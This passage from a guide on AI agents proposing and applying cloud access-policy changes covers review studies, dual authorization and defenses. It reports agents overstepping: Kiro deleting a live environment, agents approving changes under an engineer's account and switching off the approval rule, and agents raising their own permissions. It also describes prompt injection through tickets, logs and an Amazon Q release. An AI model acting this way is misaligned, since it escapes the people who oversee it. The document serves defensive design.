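1. Each principal represents one square of the computer's memory, and its rights record what the square contains.
2. Each command imitates one step of the computation. Creating a new principal adds another square of memory.
3. One command adds the right in question, but only if the computation stops.

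A program that could always determine whether the right might spread could therefore determine whether any given computation will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

The result is easy to overstate. It applies to a method that must work for every conceivable set of commands, so it doesn't show that questions about AWS, with its own fixed commands, are impossible to answer. It also doesn't affect the comparison of two fixed policies, where nothing changes while the solver works. Three kinds of restriction make questions about spreading rights answerable:

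- **Nobody can create principals or objects.** The number of possible tables is then finite. With ten principals, ten objects and three rights there are 300 places for a right, and so 2³⁰⁰ tables. A program could in theory go through them all, but not in practice.
- **Commands also never remove rights.** The checker can then apply every command it can, again and again, until nothing changes. Each round before the last adds at least one right, so there can be at most 300 such rounds. The graph search is a simple case of this method.
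- **Each command makes only one change.** Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that a program can always answer the question in this case, even if commands can create principals, though it may take a very long time.

Practical tools rely on restrictions like the first two, so they can miss a route in which somebody creates a new role or deletes a Deny statement. Acme can reduce this risk by treating any principal that can rewrite policies as if it already had all the access its guardrail policies permit. This will overstate what some principals can do, but the checker won't have to predict which policies they might write.

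### Can a model find these routes?

There is little direct evidence on how well language models find indirect routes in access policies. In the closest tests, by Vatsa and colleagues, older reasoning models did only somewhat better than guessing at single access decisions, and an indirect route depends on several such decisions in a row. A model that judged each step correctly 90% of the time would get every step of a four-step route right about 66% of the time, if its errors were independent. Testing newer models on accounts where the routes are known would show whether they do better.

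A model's answer is much more useful when it gives a route than when it gives none, because each step of a proposed route is a concrete request that a policy checker can confirm or reject. A false route takes only a few minutes to rule out. A claim that DevDeploy has no route to the payroll files has no such steps to check. Acme should rely on the graph search to conclude that no route exists, and use the model to look for routes the search missed.

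Those missed routes often run through things that no access policy mentions. For example, a build server might run any code that developers save to a shared project, or a setup script might contain a password for another account. A model that can read the company's code and documentation may find such a link. Once a person confirms it, Acme can add it to the graph as another arrow and run the search again.

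## What human reviewers catch and miss

A policy checker can show that a draft lets ReportJob read the 2019 payroll, but somebody still has to decide whether Acme wants that. A human reviewer may also know, for example, that `finance/2026/misc.csv` contains salaries, even though no policy mentions it.

An approval adds nothing if the reviewer approves everything. Suppose a share b of all drafts are bad, and a reviewer approves a share u of the bad drafts and a share g of the good ones. The share of bad drafts among the approved changes is then

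bu / (bu + (1 − b)g)

A reviewer approves a share u of the bad drafts and a share g of the good ones. If u equals g, the share of bad changes among those approved is the same as the share among the drafts, b, so the review has made no difference. If 5% of drafts are bad and the reviewer approves half of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones, the share of bad changes falls to 2.8%. Acme can't work out u or g from its overall approval rate, because that rate combines them.

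### PolicySummarizer

Reviewers need to understand what a policy allows before they can judge it. Vatsa and colleagues designed PolicySummarizer to describe this briefly without relying on a model to be right:

1. Software translates the policy into a formula and builds a finite-state automaton from it. This is a simple machine that reads a resource name one character at a time and accepts only the names the policy allows.
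2. The software converts the automaton into a regular expression that matches exactly the same names. For the musician's two-statement policy, the expression has more than 4,000 characters.
3. A model, Claude Sonnet 4, shortens the expression. The musician's becomes one pattern for songs and one for lyrics.
4. The software counts the names that both versions match and divides by the number that at least one of them matches.
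5. If the result reaches a threshold set in advance, the reviewer sees the short version. Otherwise the reviewer sees the long, exact one.

The researchers tested this on 746 AWS, Azure and Google Cloud policies. The model's summary exactly matched the policy in 689 cases (92%) and had no or negligible overlap with it in 34 (5%). The average similarity was 0.93, but only 23 summaries were partly right. The researchers kept the best of five attempts for each policy, so the results would have been worse without retries. When the model described the access that a changed policy added, 25 of its 340 valid descriptions had no overlap with the access actually added.

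The threshold catches these failures, but a summary can score high and still omit something serious. Suppose a policy lets ReportJob read `finance/2026/*` and one other file, `hr/salaries.csv`. A summary that leaves out the salary file misses only one of an enormous number of possible file names, so it scores almost exactly 1. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a score of 1.0 for important reviews. The software must then check for exact equality, because a rounded score could let this summary pass.

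PolicySummarizer also counts AWS names only up to 100 characters long. It describes only resources, so a reviewer who relied on it wouldn't see that a draft had dropped a network limit or added permission to delete files.

### A trial with 41 reviewers

Vatsa and colleagues tested PolicySummarizer on 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS and with its access management at about 3 out of 5. In the audit task, participants examined a policy with several restrictive statements and one broad statement that opened every S3 bucket. In the change-review task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed what access the new one added and removed. Everyone did each task first with the raw policy text and then again with the tool.

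| Sub-task | Correct with raw text | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: list everything the policy allows | 25 (61.0%) | 41 (100%) |
| Audit: name an allowed file outside the reports bucket | 29 (70.7%) | 35 (85.4%) |
| Change review: list added access | 18 (43.9%) | 39 (95.1%) |
| Change review: list removed access | 16 (39.0%) | 38 (92.7%) |

The biggest improvement, from 39.0% to 92.7%, was in the change-review task. The two versions in that task allowed exactly the same access, so the correct answer was "none" both times. The rise therefore measures a drop in false alarms. It can't show that reviewers caught more dangerous changes, although the researchers describe it as better fault detection. Someone who always answered "nothing changed" would have got full marks, and a solver could have shown that the versions were equivalent.

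Reducing false alarms is still useful because each one takes up somebody's time. The audit task is better evidence of how well people catch over-grants. With only the raw text, 16 of the 41 participants failed to list everything allowed by a policy that opened every bucket.

The fixed order gave the tool an advantage, since participants had already practiced on the same policies. To estimate how much this helped, the researchers assumed that practice explained the whole improvement in naming an outside file, where failures fell from twelve with the raw text to six with the tool. If practice also halved the mistakes on the other three sub-tasks, about 33, 30 and 29 people would have got them right on a second try. With the tool, 41, 39 and 38 did. The tool probably did help, but a group that read the raw text twice would have been a better test. Administrators who edit policies every day might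 do better with the raw text, and so gain less from the tool.

### Approval fatigue

These participants had only two cases to review, while someone supervising an agent may get dozens of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. For better evidence, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model that checked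 the same commands blocked 89%.

The testers added very little to the model's check. They refused only six commands that the model allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands. The gap between the model and the testers is large enough to take seriously, though the comparison has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real projects to protect, which may have made them less careful. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the model would block safe ones.

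*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller change in the same direction in real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The study can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved.

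Sending reviewers fewer approval requests doesn't by itself help them catch more overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others set rules in advance to allow, ask about or never permit certain kinds of action, such as deleting something. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided on each action.

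Most of the people who wrote the rules had put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. For Acme, a rule that ReportJob may never read payroll would be more useful than a rule to ask each time.

### Access reviews and suggested answers

Companies also check old permissions in periodic access reviews, where managers confirm or revoke what their staff can do. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten experts, who estimated on average that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. The paper also cites a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2%. If the experts' average applied to that organization, its reviewers removed at most about 5% of the excess access.

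Baumer and colleagues then tested whether a suggested answer changes what people decide. They asked 102 people, mostly students, to review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive. The form preselected "accept" for one group and "reject" for another, and left the choice blank for a third:

| Preselected answer | Permissions kept | Excessive share of those kept | Average time |
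|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The "reject" group revoked more permissions, but often the wrong ones. All three groups kept too many permissions, even though no real user would have lost access.

The researchers also regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. When it was right, 17.8% of the permissions people kept were excessive, compared with 23.8% when it was wrong. People therefore deferred to the preselected answer to some extent but mostly decided for themselves.

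Advice from a model, such as Entra's Access Review Agent, may influence reviewers more than a preselected answer does, because its reasons could make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

### What a reviewer should see

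Reviewers make better decisions when they can see more than the next command. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had said to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent had copied full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Its request to send that file to the auditor looked harmless. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

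| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organizing the facts probably helped too, but with 20 people per group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Nobody in the study saw a false statement of the consequence, so the results don't show whether reviewers would notice one.

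*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

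For an access change, the equivalent of a raw command is the policy text. A reviewer needs to compare what somebody wanted with what the change would do. Take the model's draft that was supposed to tidy up ReportJob's policy:

| Item | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Purpose, in the requester's words | "Make this policy easier to read" |
| Access added | Reading 10,500 more files under `finance/` |
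| Access removed | None |
| Witness request | Read `finance/2019/payroll.csv`: refused now, allowed after the change |
| Reach | ReportJob and the developers who control what it runs; includes payroll |
| Way back | Restore the old policy; nobody can recall copied files |

A reviewer can reject this without knowing any policy language, because tidying up shouldn't add access to 10,500 files. The purpose should be copied from the original request, since a paraphrase by the model could repeat its misunderstanding. A policy checker and a list of the bucket's files can show what access is added and provide the witness request, and the graph search can show who else gains access through ReportJob. If any of these checks doesn't finish, the request shown to the reviewer should include that fact.

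The last row also affects how carefully people need to read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from an action.

The approval must also apply only to the draft the reviewer saw. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes tying it to a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the draft's text. The approval works once, expires soon, and fails if anyone alters the draft. The paper also proposes limiting how many high-risk changes one person may approve in a given period. Further changes wait in a queue, and the organization publishes its length so managers can see when reviewers are overloaded.

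Acme can test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a bad draft to the queue, with the software set so that approving it has no effect. Ten such drafts would give only a rough estimate of the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, but that could be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most of them from one who catches hardly any.

### Two approvers

Amazon introduced peer review after the Kiro outage. Security standards call a strict form of peer review "dual authorization." *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), a catalog from the US standards agency NIST, includes it in several rules, two of which matter most for access changes. The rule for sensitive commands, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires approval from two authorized people and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The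 rule for system changes, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, adds that both people need the skills to judge the change and are accountable for it.

A second approver helps most when the two approvers make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if half of each person's misses come from a misleading summary that they both believe, both will miss about 11%. Two administrators who read the same summary are therefore a weaker check than an administrator who compares the policy with the specification and a payroll manager who decides whether ReportJob should have access to salaries.

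Sharing the decision can also make each person less careful. Baumer and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly keeps a permission shares the blame with everyone who approved it before, while someone who wrongly revokes one is solely responsible.

Approval records can show two approvers where only one person, or nobody, made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined this at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. From October 3, each code change needed approval from an account other than its author's before it could enter the main version. Excluding automatic software updates, all 263 changes made by mid-October met this rule, but for 71 of them the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision and others were the agent's own, but nobody recorded which. An agent had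 also worked on 57 of the 71 changes. Agents had earlier used the same account to switch the rule off around individual changes.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the rule. Separate accounts don't guarantee independent judgment, though. One of Bashi's engineers left the line-by-line reading to review agents and checked what they found. Manji notes that this could leave the engineer with the agents' blind spots. Both engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. For ReportJob, a reviewer could ask the finance team which files the report uses.

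An approval should also be a plain yes or no. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. The system recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went ahead without the fix.

A model can't be one of the two approvers in NIST's rules, which call for individuals and, for system changes, accountable individuals. Nandakumara of Illumio similarly told Zorz that the organization that turns on an agent remains responsible for what the agent does. A model can still be a valuable additional check. When an employee at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the company's model check caught the mismatch.

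For such a check to be reasonably independent, the reviewing model should:

- come from a different company than the model that wrote the draft;
- see the original request and the policy checker's results, but not the drafting model's explanation;
- run under an identity that the drafting agent can't use.

Even then, prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction, could affect both models. An example is a line in a ticket saying that security has already approved the change. It makes sense to let the reviewing model stop a change, but not to let its approval replace a person's where a mistake could do serious damage. The fact that people caught so little in Anthropic's experiment is not a strong reason to remove the person here. The testers were busy with coding work and didn't know that the study was measuring their approvals, while the payroll manager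 would see a few requests that depend on knowledge the model may not have. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When the change can't wait

The usual objection to all this is that it delays urgent work. The delay usually comes from waiting for the reviewer, since Hossain's volunteers needed only about half a minute to read a request with well-organized facts. At Bashi, the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the rule took hold, although Manji warns that other parts of the process changed at the same time.

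Whether to wait for a review depends on how much the delay costs. In the earlier example with invented numbers, reviewing a change to granting rights prevented an average loss of $3,200. If an outage costs Acme $10,000 an hour, the review is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 19 minutes. If the finance team only wants its report a day sooner, waiting costs little.

NIST's rules allow for emergencies but don't exempt everything urgent. An older version, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, waived dual authorization when public or environmental safety required an immediate response. Under the current version, organizations should consider the risk of requiring dual authorization in such cases. Similarly, *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes emergency "break-glass" access as a recognized clinical requirement.

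Acme could prepare an emergency role that lets an on-call engineer stop a runaway process or restore a service. A second person would approve the role's permissions while there is time to read them, so nobody would have to approve a new policy during an outage. The role shouldn't include access to payroll, because if someone copied payroll files, a review the next day couldn't undo it.

Somebody also has to make sure the later review happens. During a security emergency at Bashi, the team merged 16 changes without the required approval, and had merged another a day earlier. Thirteen of the 17 received approval afterwards, and four never did.

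## Applying a change safely

Once Acme has approved the narrow policy for ReportJob, a model needs permission to edit policies if it is to apply the change. Policies also set the model's own permissions, so it may be able to raise them.

### How an agent can raise its own permissions

Suppose Acme gives an agent called AccessBot this statement so that it can edit roles:

```json
{ "Effect": "Allow",
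  "Action": "iam:PutRolePolicy",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/*" }
```

`iam:PutRolePolicy` writes a policy directly into a role. The last asterisk covers every role in the account, including AccessBot's, so the agent could give itself access to payroll with a single command.

Excluding AccessBot's role from the statement blocks only the most direct way for the agent to expand its own access. The agent could still write a broad policy into another role it can assume. With a few more similar permissions, it could add itself to the trust policy of a more powerful role or remove its own permissions boundary. If AccessBot's permissions come from a policy stored separately from the role, the agent could publish a new version of that policy. Acme should run the graph search for indirect routes from AccessBot's role before turning the agent on.

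This can happen without any bad intent. Suppose the finance team asks AccessBot why the nightly report is failing. The agent tries to open one of the files, and AWS denies the request. Granting itself access would let it open the file, but the permission would probably remain after the report was fixed.

### Separating the proposal from the change

It is safer to give the model no permission to edit policies at all. The model proposes a change, and a fixed program checks and applies it. This program is ordinary software that follows the same steps every time and ignores any explanation the model gives. For ReportJob, the steps could be:

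1. The model reads the current policies and submits the role's name, the complete new policy and a hash of the policy it would replace.
2. The program rejects the proposal if the role isn't on a list of roles it may change.
3. It fetches the policy now in force and compares it with the hash. If somebody has edited the policy since the model read it, the program stops. Otherwise it might erase a Deny statement that a colleague added that morning.
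4. It runs the policy checker against the floor and the ceiling, and treats an unfinished check as a failure.
5. It looks up whether the right person has approved this exact draft.
6. It obtains credentials that last 15 minutes and can edit only ReportJob's role. In AWS, a session policy can narrow the program's usual permissions in this way.
7. It saves the old policy, writes the new one and reads it back to confirm the result.

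The model must not be able to edit the program's code, its list of roles or the ceilings. Such edits change who can get access, so people should make them.

The program may have bugs, so Acme also needs a guardrail policy. If it keeps the roles for AccessBot and the fixed program under the path `access-tools/`, an SCP could include this statement:

```json
{ "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["iam:Put*", "iam:Attach*", "iam:Update*",
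             "iam:Delete*", "iam:Detach*"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/access-tools/*" }
```

Nobody in the accounts under this SCP can rewrite those roles, whatever their own policies allow. Policies stored separately from the roles need similar protection. Administrators normally manage SCPs from the organization's management account, which SCPs don't restrict, so neither AccessBot nor the program should run there. Acme can also limit the program to editing roles that have a permissions boundary, so a bad draft can't give a role more access than its boundary allows.

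Expected loss is a reasonable measure of the risk from honest mistakes. But if an outsider gains control of the model, Acme should assume that the model will propose the most harmful change the program accepts, and repeat it as fast as the program allows. Suppose the program applies up to 20 changes an hour without approval, and nobody notices for three hours. If it accepts only changes to test data access, the outsider gets up to 60 grants of test data, but if it also accepts changes to payroll access, the outsider needs only one grant to get into payroll.

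AWS recommends a similar approach in the four security principles for agents it published in April 2026: secure development, traditional controls, enforcement by deterministic software outside the agent, and autonomy that an agent earns through evaluation. Deterministic software always gives the same answer to the same request. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes a service that follows the third principle, checking agents' tool calls with controls that "operate outside of the agent code".

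### Two accounts of the Kiro incident

The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated an environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour interruption. The incident involved a problem with the agent's permissions.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role had affected one service in one of its 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it called the newspaper's claim of a second event "entirely false". In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and it didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

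The two accounts disagree about blame but are largely compatible. Kiro could delete the environment only if its permissions allowed it. Whether the fault lay in the agent's judgment or its role, deleting a live environment should require an identity the agent doesn't have, because nobody can guarantee that the agent will always choose well.

Amazon also argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The misconfigured role would give any person or tool the same permission, but that doesn't show that the risk is the same. If a person with this role would wrongly delete a live environment in one session out of 1,000, and an agent would do so in one out of 200, a session would be five times as likely to end in a wrongful deletion when the agent has the role. These rates are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from this incident.

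Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems. That is sensible, but a reviewer can approve a harmful deletion by mistake. The deletion will still fail if the role running it lacks permission to delete.

### An identity for each agent

The program that proposes a change and the one that applies it need separate identities. Companies have often run several programs under one role, so an intruder who took over one program gained the access granted to all of them. In December 2026 AWS previewed a way to give each agent its own identity. The news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) relays AWS's description.

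The feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. Before issuing credentials to a program, AWS compares the program's environment with a template describing the environment in which the genuine program should be running. A copy of AccessBot on another server should therefore get no credentials.

Both kinds of credential are short-lived. A signed token called a JWT lasts at most an hour. An X.509 certificate lasts 12 hours by default, and an administrator can shorten this to as little as one hour. The feature works with AWS's Kubernetes service, which runs packaged programs, and with two parts of AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents. A company can manage identities for all its accounts centrally, and its organization ID appears in the resource names, which helps auditors.

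If a thief steals a credential at a random moment, it will on average have half its lifetime left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six hours for a 12-hour certificate. Both are better than a password that works for years, but even 30 minutes is long enough to copy many files.

A short credential lifetime gives much less protection against an outsider who controls the agent through its instructions. The agent is still the genuine program running in the right environment, so it keeps receiving new credentials. Its identity shows only which program is making a request, not whose instructions it is following.

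KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) warns that an agent with a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever identity it carries. AWS's principle is to give an agent "no more access than the person it's working for". That limit is far too high for access changes, because an administrator may be able to edit every role at Acme, while an agent that drafts policies for that administrator only needs to read them.

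Another AWS product, AgentCore Identity, includes a vault for users' access tokens, according to AWS. If a token never enters the model's input, the model can't copy it into a reply, but an outsider may still be able to get the agent to use the token on their behalf.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an example from a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

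The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler was working with both its own permissions and the customer's, and its request to write the file didn't indicate which it was using. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has authority and is led to use it for someone who doesn't.

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and they didn't have one.

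A model that can change access is at risk of becoming a confused deputy, and its mistakes are harder to prevent. A programmer could have made the compiler check the file name. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and no known method reliably keeps it from following instructions in the material. For access changes, outsiders can often write some of that material:

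| What the agent reads | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| A ticket | Any employee, and sometimes a customer |
| A log | Anyone who sends a request, even if the system refuses it |
| A resource name or tag | Anyone who can create or label a resource |

Logs are a particular problem because they can include text chosen by the person requesting access. When AWS refuses a request, for example, the log can include the name that the requester's software gives for itself. A model that investigates the refusal reads that text and may then grant the requester access.

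The security company Zenity describes attackers hiding instructions in documents, emails and tickets, for example as white text on a white background, so that a person reading the ticket sees only an ordinary request. Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, a list of the group's findings, includes a case in which text submitted through a web form led to data being stolen from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, without any employee clicking anything.

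A contractor's ticket might ask for access to a test folder but contain a hidden instruction to add the contractor to the payroll role. If AccessBot can edit policies, it may make that change. If it can only propose changes, the fixed program will find that the draft exceeds the ceiling and that nobody responsible for payroll has approved it.

The program has to check that whoever is responsible for the data has approved the change. The agent's own authority doesn't show that the change is authorized, because the agent works for many people. The contractor can't authorize it either, because the ticket asks for access the contractor doesn't have. The program should look up the approval in a system that the model can't write to, and ignore any statement in the ticket that someone has approved the change.

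### Amazon Q and AgentCorruption

In July 2025 an outsider got hostile instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, telling it to delete files and cloud resources. In a reconstruction published by Zenity Labs, Michael Bargury blames a rogue change to the project's code on GitHub and mistakes in automation, among other things.

According to AWS's security bulletin, the outsider used an overly broad GitHub token found in the build system's settings. The malicious code shipped in version 1.84 of the assistant's code editor extension, but a syntax error kept it from running. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.

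The token had more permissions than it needed, and the attacker's mistake protected customers. The instructions arrived in an official update, so a filter that checked only tickets and emails would have missed them. Limiting the assistant's permissions works wherever the instructions come from. With read-only credentials, the assistant could not have deleted anyone's cloud resources.

In October 2026 Zenity Labs disclosed AgentCorruption, a series of attacks on agents that run on AgentCore. According to Zenity Labs, the first stage used a single prompt to a public agent to expose the metadata service, the agent's cloud identity and a copy of its packaged software. The agent's default role and the stolen credentials then let the researchers find and call other agents in the same region, and read, delete and tamper with private conversations.

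As in the Capital One theft, the attack combined leaked credentials with a role that was too broad. Zenity Labs claims in the series title that one prompt "collapsed the entire cloud security model". This is an exaggeration if the credentials gave only the access that the default role permitted, as the summaries suggest. A narrower role would have limited the damage even after the credentials leaked.

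Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found that the default roles created by an AgentCore starter toolkit were too broad. An attacker who took over one agent could read other agents' memories and copy private software packages. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing and are not recommended for live systems. The warning doesn't change the roles themselves, so customers should write a specific role for each agent. Where the platform allows it, they should also block anything the agent runs from reaching the metadata service.

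In another AgentCore flaw, a limit on permissions did contain the damage. AWS (2026) describes a problem in the harness, the software that runs an agent and its tools. Until July 31, 2026, the harness accepted tool requests that a caller had written into a message, although such requests should come from the model. Training the model better would not have helped, because callers could bypass its decision. But they could use only the tools that the customer had set up. AWS now rejects these requests before they reach the agent.

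### What each defense guarantees

The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports Bargury's distinction between hard and soft boundaries. Hard boundaries make certain actions technically impossible. Soft boundaries, such as instructions to the model, only make those actions less likely, and Bargury calls them "an imaginary boundary".

That is too dismissive where the danger is an honest mistake, because halving the number of mistakes halves the harm they cause. Against an attacker who can keep trying, it is close to the truth. If a filter stops 99% of hostile messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

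1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer.

The defenses in this section differ a great deal in what they can promise:

| Defense | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model never to grant payroll access | Nothing | Other text persuades the model to do it |
| Filtering out hostile text | Nothing about any single message | An attacker finds wording that passes |
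| Approval by a person | Somebody had a chance to refuse | The person approves a bad change |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen credential stops working by a known time | The thief uses it before then |
| A narrow role for the model | AWS refuses any action outside the role | The model misuses an action the role allows |
| A fixed program with a policy checker | No change the program applies goes beyond the ceiling | The change is within the ceiling but wrong |
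| A guardrail policy | No policy below it can exceed the limit | Anything the limit allows |

Even the guarantees in the last four rows hold only if the software works and Acme has set it up correctly. A company can use both soft and hard boundaries, but it should choose the hard ones as if the soft ones had already failed.

Hard boundaries also prevent some useful work. According to The Decoder, Zenity observed that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure. A company can do the same when an urgent request exceeds the ceiling and somebody raises the ceiling to allow it. Acme should therefore review a change to a ceiling at least as carefully as the grant that prompted it.

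### Rolling out a change in stages

A change that passes every check can still break something. Suppose Acme has 300 reporting jobs like ReportJob, each with its own role, and in January 2027 they all have to move from the 2026 files to the 2027 files. It could proceed in this order:

| Stage | What Acme does | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | Runs last year's recorded requests, with the year changed, against the new policies | Jobs that use files nobody listed |
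| Report-only | Evaluates live requests under the new policies but enforces the old ones | Needs that have appeared since the recording |
| Small group | Switches ten jobs | Reports that finish but have figures missing |
| Full application | Switches the other jobs in batches | Rare cases |
| Monitoring | Watches for refusals and unexpected reading | Seasonal needs, and misuse |
| Expiry | Ends each grant on a set date unless somebody renews it | Access that nobody needs any more |

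If a system has no report-only mode like Entra's, Acme can get a similar result by using software to check each logged request against the new policy soon after the request is made.

If three of the 300 jobs would fail, there is about a 90% chance that ten jobs chosen at random will include none of them. Acme should therefore choose unusual jobs for the small group, such as the oldest one, one that compares two years, and one that another team runs, because testing ten easy jobs would give it little information about the other 290.

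Acme should add access to the 2027 files, confirm that the job works, and only then remove access to the 2026 files. If Acme removed the old access first, the job couldn't read either set of files until the new access was added. AWS can take a short time to apply a policy change everywhere, so a test immediately after the change may still reflect the old policy.

The first three stages, like Entra's phased rollout, mostly reveal missing access. Before the rollout begins, the policy checker has to catch any policy that exposes payroll.

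**Monitoring** is easier when only the fixed program is supposed to edit policies, because alerts for any other permission change will be rare and worth investigating. The logs also have to show whether an agent or a person made each change, which is difficult when an agent runs on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's credentials.

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrates a way to trace changes in AWS to the agent session that made them. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex put a session number into the environment of the tools they start. Steele's method has the company's sign-in service record whether a person or an agent is acting and, if it is an agent, which agent and session. A recent AWS feature then passes these details to CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. If a policy changes unexpectedly, an administrator can find the session in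 which the agent changed it and see what the engineer had asked for.

Steele notes that agents generally don't try to hide. The method is therefore good for explaining ordinary mistakes but less reliable after an attack, because hostile instructions could cause an agent to remove the session number. Acme shouldn't use the label to decide what an agent may do.

**An expiry date** makes an over-grant easier to notice. If the access expires and nobody complains, Acme has learned that it probably wasn't needed. For ReportJob's access to the 2027 files, Acme could add this condition to the Allow statement:

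```json
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2028-02-01T00:00:00Z" }
}
```

The finance team should get a warning a few weeks before the access expires, so that the report doesn't fail unexpectedly. Renewals also need a review, or they can extend access that was too broad, as happened with Microsoft's storage token. An expiry date on a Deny statement widens access when the date arrives, so Acme should normally avoid one.

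### Lockout and emergency accounts

A change can also remove access from the people who would have to reverse it. Suppose a model is asked to make the `acme-data` bucket private and drafts a policy that denies every principal except ReportJob. Once applied, the policy also locks out the administrators, so they can't edit it. AWS lets the account's root user change or delete such a policy, but this helps only if somebody can find the root user's credentials.

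A policy checker can prevent many lockouts if the floor includes the permissions needed for recovery. For every proposed change to the bucket, Acme could require that

Allow(RecoveryAdmin, `s3:PutBucketPolicy`, `acme-data`, e)

remains true when RecoveryAdmin signs in from one of the approved locations, where e stands for the circumstances of the request. The draft above would fail this check, so the program wouldn't apply it.

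That check can't detect a problem with signing in. If a new Conditional Access policy requires a device that nobody has yet, the administrators keep all their permissions but can't sign in to use them. Acme needs at least two emergency accounts that don't depend on the policy it is changing. It should keep their security keys in different places and practice signing in with them.

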